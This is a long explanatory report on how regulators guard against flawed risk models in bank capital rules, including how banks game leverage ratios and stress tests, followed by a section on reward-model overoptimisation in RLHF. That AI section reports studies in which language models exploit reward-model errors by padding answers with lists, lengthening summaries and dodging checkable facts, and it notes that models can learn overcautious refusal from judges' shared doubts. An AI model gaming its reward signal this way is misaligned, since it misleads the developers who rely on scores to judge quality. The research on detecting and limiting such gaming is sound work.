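Few banks want to use their own models under these rules. A study by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, and the consultancy EY found that at least ten banks worldwide planned to apply for approval, according to *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*. *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* counted only four known applicants. In the EU, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Intesa Sanpaolo applied, according to *Revealed*. These counts cover different groups of banks at different times, so they don't show a trend, but all are small for a regime that the Committee built around models.

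UBS, whose models had missed its largest risk, and Bank of Montreal both chose the standardised approach, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). In November 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected softer rules to increase model use only slightly, on a limited number of desks.

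Britain will apply most of the remaining Basel rules from 1 January 2027 and the new rules for market-risk models from 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1 PRA publishes final rules* (2026) describes a plan under which banks keep their existing model permissions during the year between. Some British banks could therefore still be using VaR to set their capital in 2027, twenty years after the crisis began.

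The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has also proposed to soften the new tests. Its consultation *CP9/26* (June 2026) would stop the profit and loss attribution test from affecting capital for the first three years instead of the first one, until 2031 at the earliest. The PRA says it needs the time to collect data and confirm that the test is well calibrated. According to Pithia and Lagan's *FRTB regulation*, the PRA would also let banks model more of the risks that have little price data, with easier thresholds for illiquid ones. The European Central Bank has likewise accepted using the attribution test only for monitoring, provided that banks work on any very worrying results, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB response to targeted consultation on the market risk prudential framework*. If regulators keep to these positions, a desk whose model misses much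 of its actual profit and loss will face questions from its supervisor but no automatic increase in its capital requirement.

In the EU, the trading rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, with temporary changes that the European Commission adopted in June 2026. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object. For three years, a multiplier will offset the extra capital that some banks would otherwise need, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. A Reuters report in The Standard, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, calls the same decision a delay until the end of 2029, which better describes its effect on capital.

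The relief did little to encourage European banks to use models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026), published in October. The Commission had planned since May to make permanent changes and keep EU banks competitive with American ones, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a rebate for the standardised approach. It also reported that dealers were asking for a new correlation parameter that would give them credit for diversification across asset classes.

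## 2010 to 2026: floors, simple ratios and the retreat from internal models

Expected shortfall changed what banks' trading models measured, but the models still supplied the probabilities. From 2010 regulators also adopted limits that apply no matter how low a model's estimate is, and the United States later proposed to drop some models.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposure and ignores risk weights. The Basel Committee introduced it in its 2010 reforms, known as Basel III. Only Tier 1 capital counts, which is mostly shares and retained profits. Exposure includes loans, securities and other assets, plus derivatives and some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. The rule is

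Tier 1 capital / total exposure ≥ 3%,

and the largest banks need more.

The output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017, limits how much models can save. A bank works out its risk-weighted assets once with its approved models (M) and once with the standardised approach alone (S). It then uses

risk-weighted assets = max(M, 0.725 × S),

so its models can lower the total by at most 27.5%.

Either limit can constrain the bank from the 1988 example, which has $1,000 million of assets and standardised risk-weighted assets of $600 million. Suppose all its capital is Tier 1, its exposure equals its assets, and it needs capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. The bank must meet the highest of three requirements. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

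| Situation | M | S | 8% of M | 8% of 0.725 × S | 3% of exposure | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate model estimates | 500 | 600 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 (model) |
| Low model estimates | 350 | 600 | 28.0 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 34.8 (output floor) |
| Low estimates, and $200m of company loans replaced with government bonds | 230 | 400 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 (leverage ratio) |

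In the second row, the bank gains nothing by lowering its default estimates further. This is an advantage over the multiplier on VaR, which raised the charge but still let banks reduce it by lowering their estimates. But the floor has no effect in the first row, and an understatement like the one Behn and colleagues found in Germany can fall within the 27.5% reduction that the floor allows. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so cautious estimates in one portfolio can offset low ones in another.

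The leverage ratio would have been most useful against positions like UBS's $50 billion of super senior tranches. A 3% ratio would have required $1.5 billion of capital for them, however well hedged they seemed. That is a small fraction of what the bank lost on them, but it would have given the desk a reason to limit how many it held.

### Smaller balance sheets on reporting days

If a regulator measures a ratio on a few known days, a bank can improve it on those days alone, which bankers call window dressing. Suppose a bank has $30 million of capital and $1,100 million of exposure for most of the quarter, a ratio of 2.7%. On the last day it lets $100 million of overnight loans lapse, reports a ratio of 3%, and lends the money again the next morning.

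*Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) uses confidential data on the American market for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. It estimates that non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one part of this market at the end of each quarter, about 10% of its size. The market shrank by less than half that much in the turmoil of 2008. Most of the data predate the international leverage minimum, so the banks must have been responding partly to national rules and partly to the wish to look sound to investors.

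Averaging daily values removes most of the benefit of window dressing. In the example, one day at $1,000 million lowers a 90-day average from $1,100 million to about $1,099 million. The Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable in 2018 and later told large banks to disclose averages of daily values for some exposures.

The same weakness affects the capital surcharge on the world's most systemically important banks, because American regulators have calculated it partly from year-end values. In March 2026 they proposed using annual averages instead. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve and its former head of supervision, opposed the wider package but supported this change in his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026).

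### Riskier assets when the leverage ratio binds

The leverage ratio requires as much capital for government bonds as for risky loans, so a bank at the limit has a reason to swap its bonds for loans, which pay more. In the third row of the table, the bank could swap $117 million of its bonds for company loans like those it had sold, and the output floor would not require any more capital. Beyond that amount, the floor would bind and further swaps would require more capital.

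Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) measured this response among banks in the European Union in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. Banks that the new ratio was likely to constrain increased their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. They nonetheless concluded that the ratio made highly leveraged banks less likely to get into financial trouble, because the extra capital outweighed the extra risk. They measured risk with risk weights, so they would have missed a bank that chose riskier assets within the same weight.

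American regulators cited the same incentive when they eased their stricter version of the ratio for the largest banks in November 2025. They argued that the stricter ratio discouraged low-risk business such as dealing in government bonds, according to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026). The new rule caps the total requirement at 4% for these banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries. The regulators expected Tier 1 requirements to fall by less than 2% at the parent companies.

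The leverage ratio matters more once other requirements fall, and four months later the agencies proposed lowering them. Barr compared the effect of those proposals with and without the easing of the leverage requirement. The easing makes the reduction in Tier 1 requirements 0.6 percentage points larger at the parent companies and 2.3 points larger at the deposit-taking subsidiaries, because the old leverage requirement would have limited the reduction.

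### Deals that transfer risk, and deals that do not

Banks can also lower their risk weights by paying someone else to bear the first losses on a pool of loans. In a common version, the bank keeps the loans and investors agree to cover losses up to a set share of the pool. The bank then needs capital only for losses beyond that share.

Let k be the capital requirement on the pool before the deal and A the share of losses that investors cover, where A is larger than k. Under the Basel standardised formula for securitisations, the capital on the part the bank keeps, as a share of the whole pool, is very close to

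p × k × e^(−(A − k) / (p × k)).

The parameter p is 1 for ordinary securitisations and 0.5 for those that meet standards of simplicity and transparency. A bank with $1,000 million of company loans might need $80 million of capital against them. If investors agree to cover the first $125 million of losses, the requirement falls to $45.6 million with p at 1 and to $13 million with p at 0.5. According to Barr, the American proposal of March 2026 would set p at 0.5 for every securitisation, whether or not it met the standards.

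The transfer is real if the investors hand over the full $125 million at the start and the bank can draw on it as loans go bad. Together with the $13 million of capital the bank must still hold, that money covers losses of up to $138 million, compared with $80 million before the deal. The bank then holds less capital because it bears less risk, so the deal is not gaming, although the bank may use the freed $67 million to make riskier loans.

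The bank is less protected if the investors borrow $75 million of their $125 million from it and can repay the loan only from the deal. If the pool loses $125 million, they can't repay and the bank loses the $75 million. It would hold $19 million of capital against that loss, made up of the original $13 million and $6 million for its loan to the investors at a risk weight of 100%. A supervisor therefore has to check both the contract's terms and who financed the investors.

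Before 2008 many banks set up vehicles called conduits, which bought long-term assets with money borrowed for a few weeks or months. The banks promised to repay the conduits' lenders if nobody else would, so they kept nearly all the risk. They wrote these promises as short-term liquidity lines, which needed little or no capital, partly because the 1988 accord set a zero charge on credit lines of a year or less. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits, and that banks with less capital used the capital-saving guarantees more. When the conduits ran into trouble in 2007, the banks bore nearly all the losses, and the conduits' lenders were repaid on time on all but about 2.5% of the debt.

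Deals in which the bank keeps the loans on its own balance sheet leave its exposure unchanged, so they don't help it meet the leverage ratio. A bank that has to satisfy both the leverage ratio and risk-weighted requirements has less to gain from these deals than one that faces only risk-weighted requirements.

### The case for models and the case for crude rules

The best argument for models concerns which loans a bank chooses to make. The table shows the capital a bank needs for a $100 loan to a large company, using the earlier assumptions about maturity and recovery. The fixed risk weight is 100%.

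| Requirement that binds | Borrower with a PD of 0.10% | Borrower with a PD of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own default estimate | $2.37 | $11.99 |
| Standardised approach | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Output floor | $5.80 | $5.80 |
| Leverage ratio | $3.00 | $3.00 |

If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the standardised approach adds 0.8 points to the cost of either loan. Using the bank's own estimates would add 0.24 points for the safe company and 1.2 for the risky one. The fixed weight therefore makes the bank's loans uncompetitive for safe companies, which can often sell bonds instead, and cheap for risky ones. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied did lend more to safe companies once they used their own models.

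*The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros, argued for simpler financial regulation. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They argued that simple rules can also beat complex ones in finance, because a model with many parameters needs a lot of data to estimate them. When data are scarce, the model fits noise in the past data and predicts badly. A large bank's models may contain thousands of parameters for its loans and millions for its trading. The Basel text had also grown, from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in Basel III.

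In a test of about 100 of the world's largest banks, using data from the end of 2006, the leverage ratio separated the banks that later failed or needed rescue from the others better than the risk-weighted ratio did. But this result comes from a single crisis, and many of the banks, especially in Europe, did not face a leverage requirement in 2006. Those banks had spent years lowering their risk weights and had little reason to manage their leverage ratios. Once regulators enforce the leverage ratio, it may predict less well, as Goodhart's law implies.

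Martin Hellwig, an economist at the Max Planck Society, objected to calibrating capital to measured risk at all. In *Capital Regulation after the Crisis* (2010), he argued that many of the risks that matter are impossible to measure well, because they change over time and depend on how other institutions behave. For example, the chance that a bond insurer fails depends on how much protection it has sold to everyone else, which no single bank can see. UBS's hedges with such insurers had this weakness. Hellwig also thought risk weights had let banks run with equity of only a few percent of their assets, and he wanted banks to hold much more, measured against the whole balance sheet.

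Hellwig's argument is about how much capital banks should hold as well as how to measure it. A crude ratio of 3% lets a bank fill its balance sheet with risky loans while holding little capital to absorb the losses. At 15%, banks would still have an incentive to choose riskier assets, but their owners would bear far more of the losses. Defenders of internal models can fairly reply that a bank with safe assets would then need much more capital than its risks justify.

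Using several measures at once avoids some of the weaknesses of each. A bank that underestimates defaults is still subject to the leverage ratio, and one that swaps bonds for risky loans is eventually constrained by the risk-weighted requirement. The protection depends on the measures having different flaws. If a bank underestimates the risk of some company loans and the standardised weights are also too low for those loans, the output floor adds little protection.

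### The American proposal of March 2026

The largest American banks have had to calculate their capital ratios twice, once with the standardised approach and once with their own models, and meet the stricter result. On 19 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed to end this. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that the largest banks would no longer use internal models to calculate the capital for their loans, and would instead make one calculation with weights that the regulators set.

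The proposed weights are finer than those of 1988. For home loans, weights based on the ratio of the loan to the value of the house would replace the flat 50% weight, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, a summary for retail banks. A supervisor can check this ratio against documents, which is not possible for a low default probability. Lenders could still favour appraisers who give generous valuations, but the proposal shows that a rule can respond to risk without relying on the bank's own estimate of it.

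For trading, internal models would remain, and the proposal reverses the role of the standardised figure. Barr pointed out that the proposal rejects the output floor and uses the standardised result as a cap on the capital for market risk. If M is the model's figure and S the standardised one, the trading charge becomes

min(M, S).

Suppose S is $100 million and a bank's model is equally likely to give $60 million or $130 million, an average of $95 million. With a 72.5% floor on this charge alone, the bank would need $72.5 million or $130 million, an average of about $101 million. With the cap, it would need $60 million or $100 million, an average of $80 million, because its capital falls when the model's figure is too low but never rises above S when the figure is too high. Banks would also choose which desks to seek approval for, and would have little reason to seek it where the model gives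 the higher figure.

Barr counted more than 20 important points on which the proposal was weaker than the Basel standard, including a smaller charge for prices with too little data to model. He also objected to ending the double calculation, because the two methods assess risk differently and the largest banks could easily keep running the simpler one.

The proposal would lower capital requirements at the largest banks by 2.4%, according to Mondaq. Barr put the fall at 4.8% including planned changes to the Federal Reserve's stress test, and at 6% of Tier 1 requirements, or $60 billion, when the easing of the leverage ratio is also included. Most of the direct reduction comes from the surcharge on the most systemically important banks. Part of that surcharge rises with a bank's use of short-term funding from other financial firms, which can disappear in a panic. The Federal Reserve had meant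 this part to make up 20% of the banks' scores, but it turned out to be about 30% because they relied on such funding more than expected. The proposal would scale it back to 20%. Barr concluded instead that the problem was bigger than the Federal Reserve had thought.

Besides lower capital, the agencies wanted to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of model-based charges and to stop lending from moving to firms outside bank regulation, according to Mondaq's overview, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. An earlier proposal, from 2023, would have raised capital requirements by up to 20%, and banks had lobbied hard against it.

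The agencies had not issued a final rule by the start of December 2026. On 17 November the Federal Reserve asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit about the proposal because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

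Banks were still asking for changes to the proposal, including its treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. These lines now need no capital, and the proposal would count 10% of the unused amount when calculating capital. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks say they can always cancel the lines, but regulators doubt they would in a crisis. The dispute closely resembles the one over 364-day credit lines under the 1988 accord.

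### A stress test with partly hidden models

The Federal Reserve's stress test also sets capital without relying on a bank's own model. Each year its staff imagine a severe recession, estimate with their own models what each large bank would lose, and project how far its capital ratio would fall. Since 2020 the result has set a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = max(2.5%, projected fall in the capital ratio + a year of planned dividends).

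The dividends count as a share of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and it plans dividends of 0.4%, it needs a buffer of 3.4% on top of its minimum requirement.

The Federal Reserve's stress test is cautious by design. Unemployment in its scenario has to reach at least 10%, so the test doesn't become mild in good times. Conservatism is also one of the Fed's stated principles for its models, partly because the test leaves out how one bank's trouble spreads to others.

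Banks also did not know exactly how the test worked, which gave it a protection that VaR lacked. The Federal Reserve published the scenarios, descriptions of its models and each bank's results, but not the full models. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the Federal Reserve's model predicts 8% for one and 4% for the other. A bank that cannot see these errors may hold equal amounts of both, in which case the test projects the correct 6% loss. If the model is public, the bank can hold only the second kind, which lowers the projected loss to 4% although the actual loss would still be 6%.

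Banks still found ways to exploit the test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Barr describes the "macro hedges" that some began to use in the late 2010s, which were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But because the contracts were short-term, a bank in an actual downturn would have had to renew them as their price soared. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

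This example supports Barr's view that banks will game a test they can predict, but weakens the case for secrecy as the main defence. The scenario was similar enough each year that the banks didn't need to see the models. Supervisors had to recognise that the hedges were useless in practice and act on it.

### Opening the models to comment

In December 2024 banking trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, claiming that the stress test's lack of transparency broke the Administrative Procedure Act (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). The act requires agencies to let the public comment on most new rules. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models' equations, variables and coefficients and proposed to invite comments on them (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*).

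Bowman acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the change but also defended it on its merits. *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* (Volkova) reports that Bowman complained that the test was opaque, its results swung too much from year to year, and banks had no meaningful way to appeal. According to Global Finance, she said capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Her argument is serious because a hidden model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing, and a bank that has to hold billions of dollars as a result has a fair claim to know why.

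The Federal Reserve adopted its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two stress test results. If its projected fall in capital rises from 3 to 5 points, the buffer will at first reflect a fall of only 4. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

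Another change makes gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the larger loss will count. A hedge against one shock no longer helps if the other causes a larger loss. A bank that knows both shocks in advance can still hedge against both, but doing so costs more.

Barr cast the only dissenting vote and warned that the test would lose credibility. He had given his reasons a year earlier in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate. If many did so, they would hold the same assets, and a single error in the Federal Reserve's models would affect the whole system. He also predicted that public comment would push requirements down, since banks object only when a model overstates their losses.

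JPMorgan's spreadsheet error went unnoticed for a similar reason. Consumer groups or academics could point out where the Federal Reserve's models understate losses, but no outsider gains as much from finding those errors as a bank gains from finding errors that overstate losses.

Barr also thought the models were already becoming less cautious. The new versions for credit, market and operational losses would have left banks with about $115 billion more projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of bank revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relies partly on estimates from the banking industry, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

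Barr's forecasts about gaming remain untested, since the 2027 stress test will be the first to use models that went through public comment. He said the Federal Reserve conceded in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. A Federal Reserve official who favoured publishing the scenarios also accepted that banks might adjust their balance sheets in response, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. She thought the risk was small in 2026 because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers until 2027. Barr had voted against the freeze because he thought it tied capital to out-of-date risks.

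Barr proposed separating the stress test from the capital requirement. The buffer would become a fixed percentage, probably 2.5% for most of the banks, with an additional charge for large trading businesses. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private and change them quickly, and banks would have much less reason to game the results. He accepted that a fixed buffer would fit each bank's risks less closely, and wanted regulators to keep the power to set individual requirements in exceptional cases.

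## 2020 to 2026: cautious reward estimates in AI training

AI developers also rely on a measure that can be wrong. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some researchers try to guard against the reward model's errors by lowering the score where it is uncertain, for much the same reason that the Basel Committee made its risk measures conservative.

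### Overoptimisation

A reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that people will prefer it is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

so a lead of 1 point means 73% and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

Developers commonly optimise against these scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the language model itself in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's.

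An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and both methods find both kinds. At first the score and the true quality rise together. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising but quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

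### What a lower confidence bound guarantees

The theory behind cautious scores comes from work on systems that learn from a fixed set of past data and cannot run new trials. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explained in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* why such a system should not simply pick the option with the highest estimate. An option that appears only once or twice in the data has a very uncertain estimate, and among many such options some will look excellent by luck.

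Suppose the data contain 100 trials of a good option worth 1 on average, and one trial each of ten poor options worth 0 on average. If single trials have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the good option has a standard error of only 0.1. But at least one poor option will look better than the good one about 82% of the time.

The remedy is to rank the options by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin that grows with its uncertainty. Let μ be an option's true value, m its estimate and Γ its margin. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the truth at the same time. If a* is the best option and â is the one with the highest lower bound, then

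μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps hold because the margins are valid, and the middle one holds because â has the highest lower bound. The system's choice is therefore worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's margin, however uncertain the other estimates are. In the example, if the margins are three standard errors, all eleven are valid at once at least 97% of the time. The system then picks a poor option only if that option's single trial comes out above about 3.7, and the chance of this happening for any of the ten is about one in a thousand.

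Jin and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for decisions with many steps. It is hard to apply to a language model, because the margins would have to be valid for every text the model could write. The guarantee also requires data that reflect the true reward. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer padded ones, collecting more comparisons only narrows the margin around the wrong value.

### Two cautious formulas and an error they miss

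Researchers rarely have a proven margin for a reward model, so many of them estimate its uncertainty from disagreement. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preferences but with different random starting points. If m is the mean of their scores for an answer and s is the standard deviation, one cautious score is

m − k × s,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers use the variance, s², instead of s. The other common choice is the lowest score that any model in the ensemble gives. This minimum is the worst case over every way of weighting the models, so it belongs to the same family of measures as expected shortfall.

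Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived these rules from a single expression,

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r stands for the models' scores. A very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly m − s²/(2β).

The next table applies the rules to three invented answers, with k set to 1.

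| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Off-topic | 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Padded with a long list | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 | 7 | 3 |

The off-topic answer has the highest mean score. Both cautious rules reject it because Model 3 gave it a low score, but they select the padded answer, which all three models overrate by 4 to 6 points. Raising k doesn't help, because the models' scores are equally spread for the padded and correct answers, so both lose the same amount.

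If the padded answer had really been worth 8, the three models could have given it the same scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that the scores and the disagreement between them are not enough to detect an error that all the models share. Finding one requires outside evidence, such as an answer someone has checked, or a further assumption about how the models err.

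### The first ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both cautious rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They borrowed a design from Gao and colleagues (2023), in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. Coste's team used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. They could then score any answer with the gold model and see when quality began to fall. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

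They increased best-of-n sampling to 12,500 answers per question and saw no overoptimisation with either cautious rule. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the plain mean of the five scores also improved quality but led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

Caution was less effective in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

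These are large benefits, but the design hides errors that the small models learn from the gold model. If the gold model overrates long lists, the small models will learn to overrate them, and the experiment will count long lists as good answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They tested ensembles of five reward models. In some, the models shared the same initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on preferences. Ensembles whose models each had their own initial training were more diverse and gave better results.

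The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the original language model. The ensembles are the more diverse kind, and each member has 3 billion parameters.

| Score used to select | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
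| Minimum of five | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Most of the gain came from using several models, and caution added nothing here. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only when smaller reward models scored summaries.

The reinforcement learning results are more direct evidence that a cautious score can be exploited. The next table shows dialogue quality after training against the smallest reward models, again scored by the larger one. A lower KL penalty allows more optimisation.

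| KL penalty | Single reward model | Mean of five | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

When the researchers cut the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, quality under the cautious score fell from 1.70 to 0.64. It was still much better than with a single reward model, but it fell further than with the plain mean. Ensembles of larger reward models showed no such fall at these penalties. However, the larger model that judged quality had learned from the same preferences as the reward models. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge, they found more overoptimisation, even with the largest reward models.

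Eisenstein and colleagues also identified specific errors that the ensembles did not remove. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data contained a list, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

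These last runs used the plain mean. Using the minimum instead would probably not have prevented the changes in length, because they also appeared when the researchers trained against each member alone. The minimum might have limited the lists, since only three of the five members produced them at the 50% rate.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) produced a cautious score without an ensemble. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. The error is larger for answers unlike those the network was trained on, so the method lowers the scores of answers where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong.

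Experiments on the method used best-of-n sampling, with a language model of 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. The small network had learned only from answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), which were also one of the three tests. The other two were harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Peak" is the best result at any number of samples.

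| Test | Reward model: peak | Reward model: at 512 | With penalty: peak | With penalty: at 512 | Penalty alone: at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Reasoning tasks | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On school maths, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 samples by almost 10 points and nearly eliminated the decline. It also helped a lot on the reasoning tasks, but accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of samples grew. Picking the most familiar answer, without using the reward model, worked twice as well. If a score is bad enough, using a cautious version can be worse than ignoring the score.

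The penalty is itself a proxy, because it measures familiarity rather than correctness. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The researchers think the answer looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format. A wrong answer in the right format might well have escaped the penalty.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a case that this kind of penalty would miss, because the scorer's largest error is on an output that is already common and therefore familiar. Selecting for the score then lowers true reward from the start. Under one optimisation method, the score reached 0.87 while the true reward was 0.04.

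Researchers can also build caution into the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model against a search for high-scoring answers, so that it is pessimistic where the search would exploit its errors. In a summarisation test, answers selected with the retrained model were significantly better than those selected with the original. The theoretical guarantee applies only if the data cover the kinds of answers the search chooses.

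### How much error reward models share

Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information a group of AI judges provides. If J judges make errors of equal size and the average correlation between the errors is ρ, the group is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their test, four judges were worth about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another AI judge. Any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

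They then compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The mean score selected a correct answer for 12 problems (10.0%), and the minimum and the uncertainty-penalised score each did so for 13 (10.8%). Using all five judges was 2.8 percentage points better than using one. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from caution, and the language model was weak, with only 3% of its answers correct.

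Shared errors also matter when the language model keeps training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined score of several AI evaluators. Accuracy on school maths rose at first, then fell while the combined score kept rising. The model appears to have found answers that several evaluators overrated. Taking the lowest evaluator score does not protect against answers that all of them overrate.

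An error in the other direction can also persist. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), if AI judges share a doubt, a model trained on their scores learns to refuse, even if the judges are combined into a jury.

### Postponing the decline

A cautious score may delay overoptimisation instead of preventing it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly when the decline sets in. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, so the very highest scores eventually go to wrong answers. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at about

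n = e^((μc − μw)² / (2 × (σw − σc)²)).

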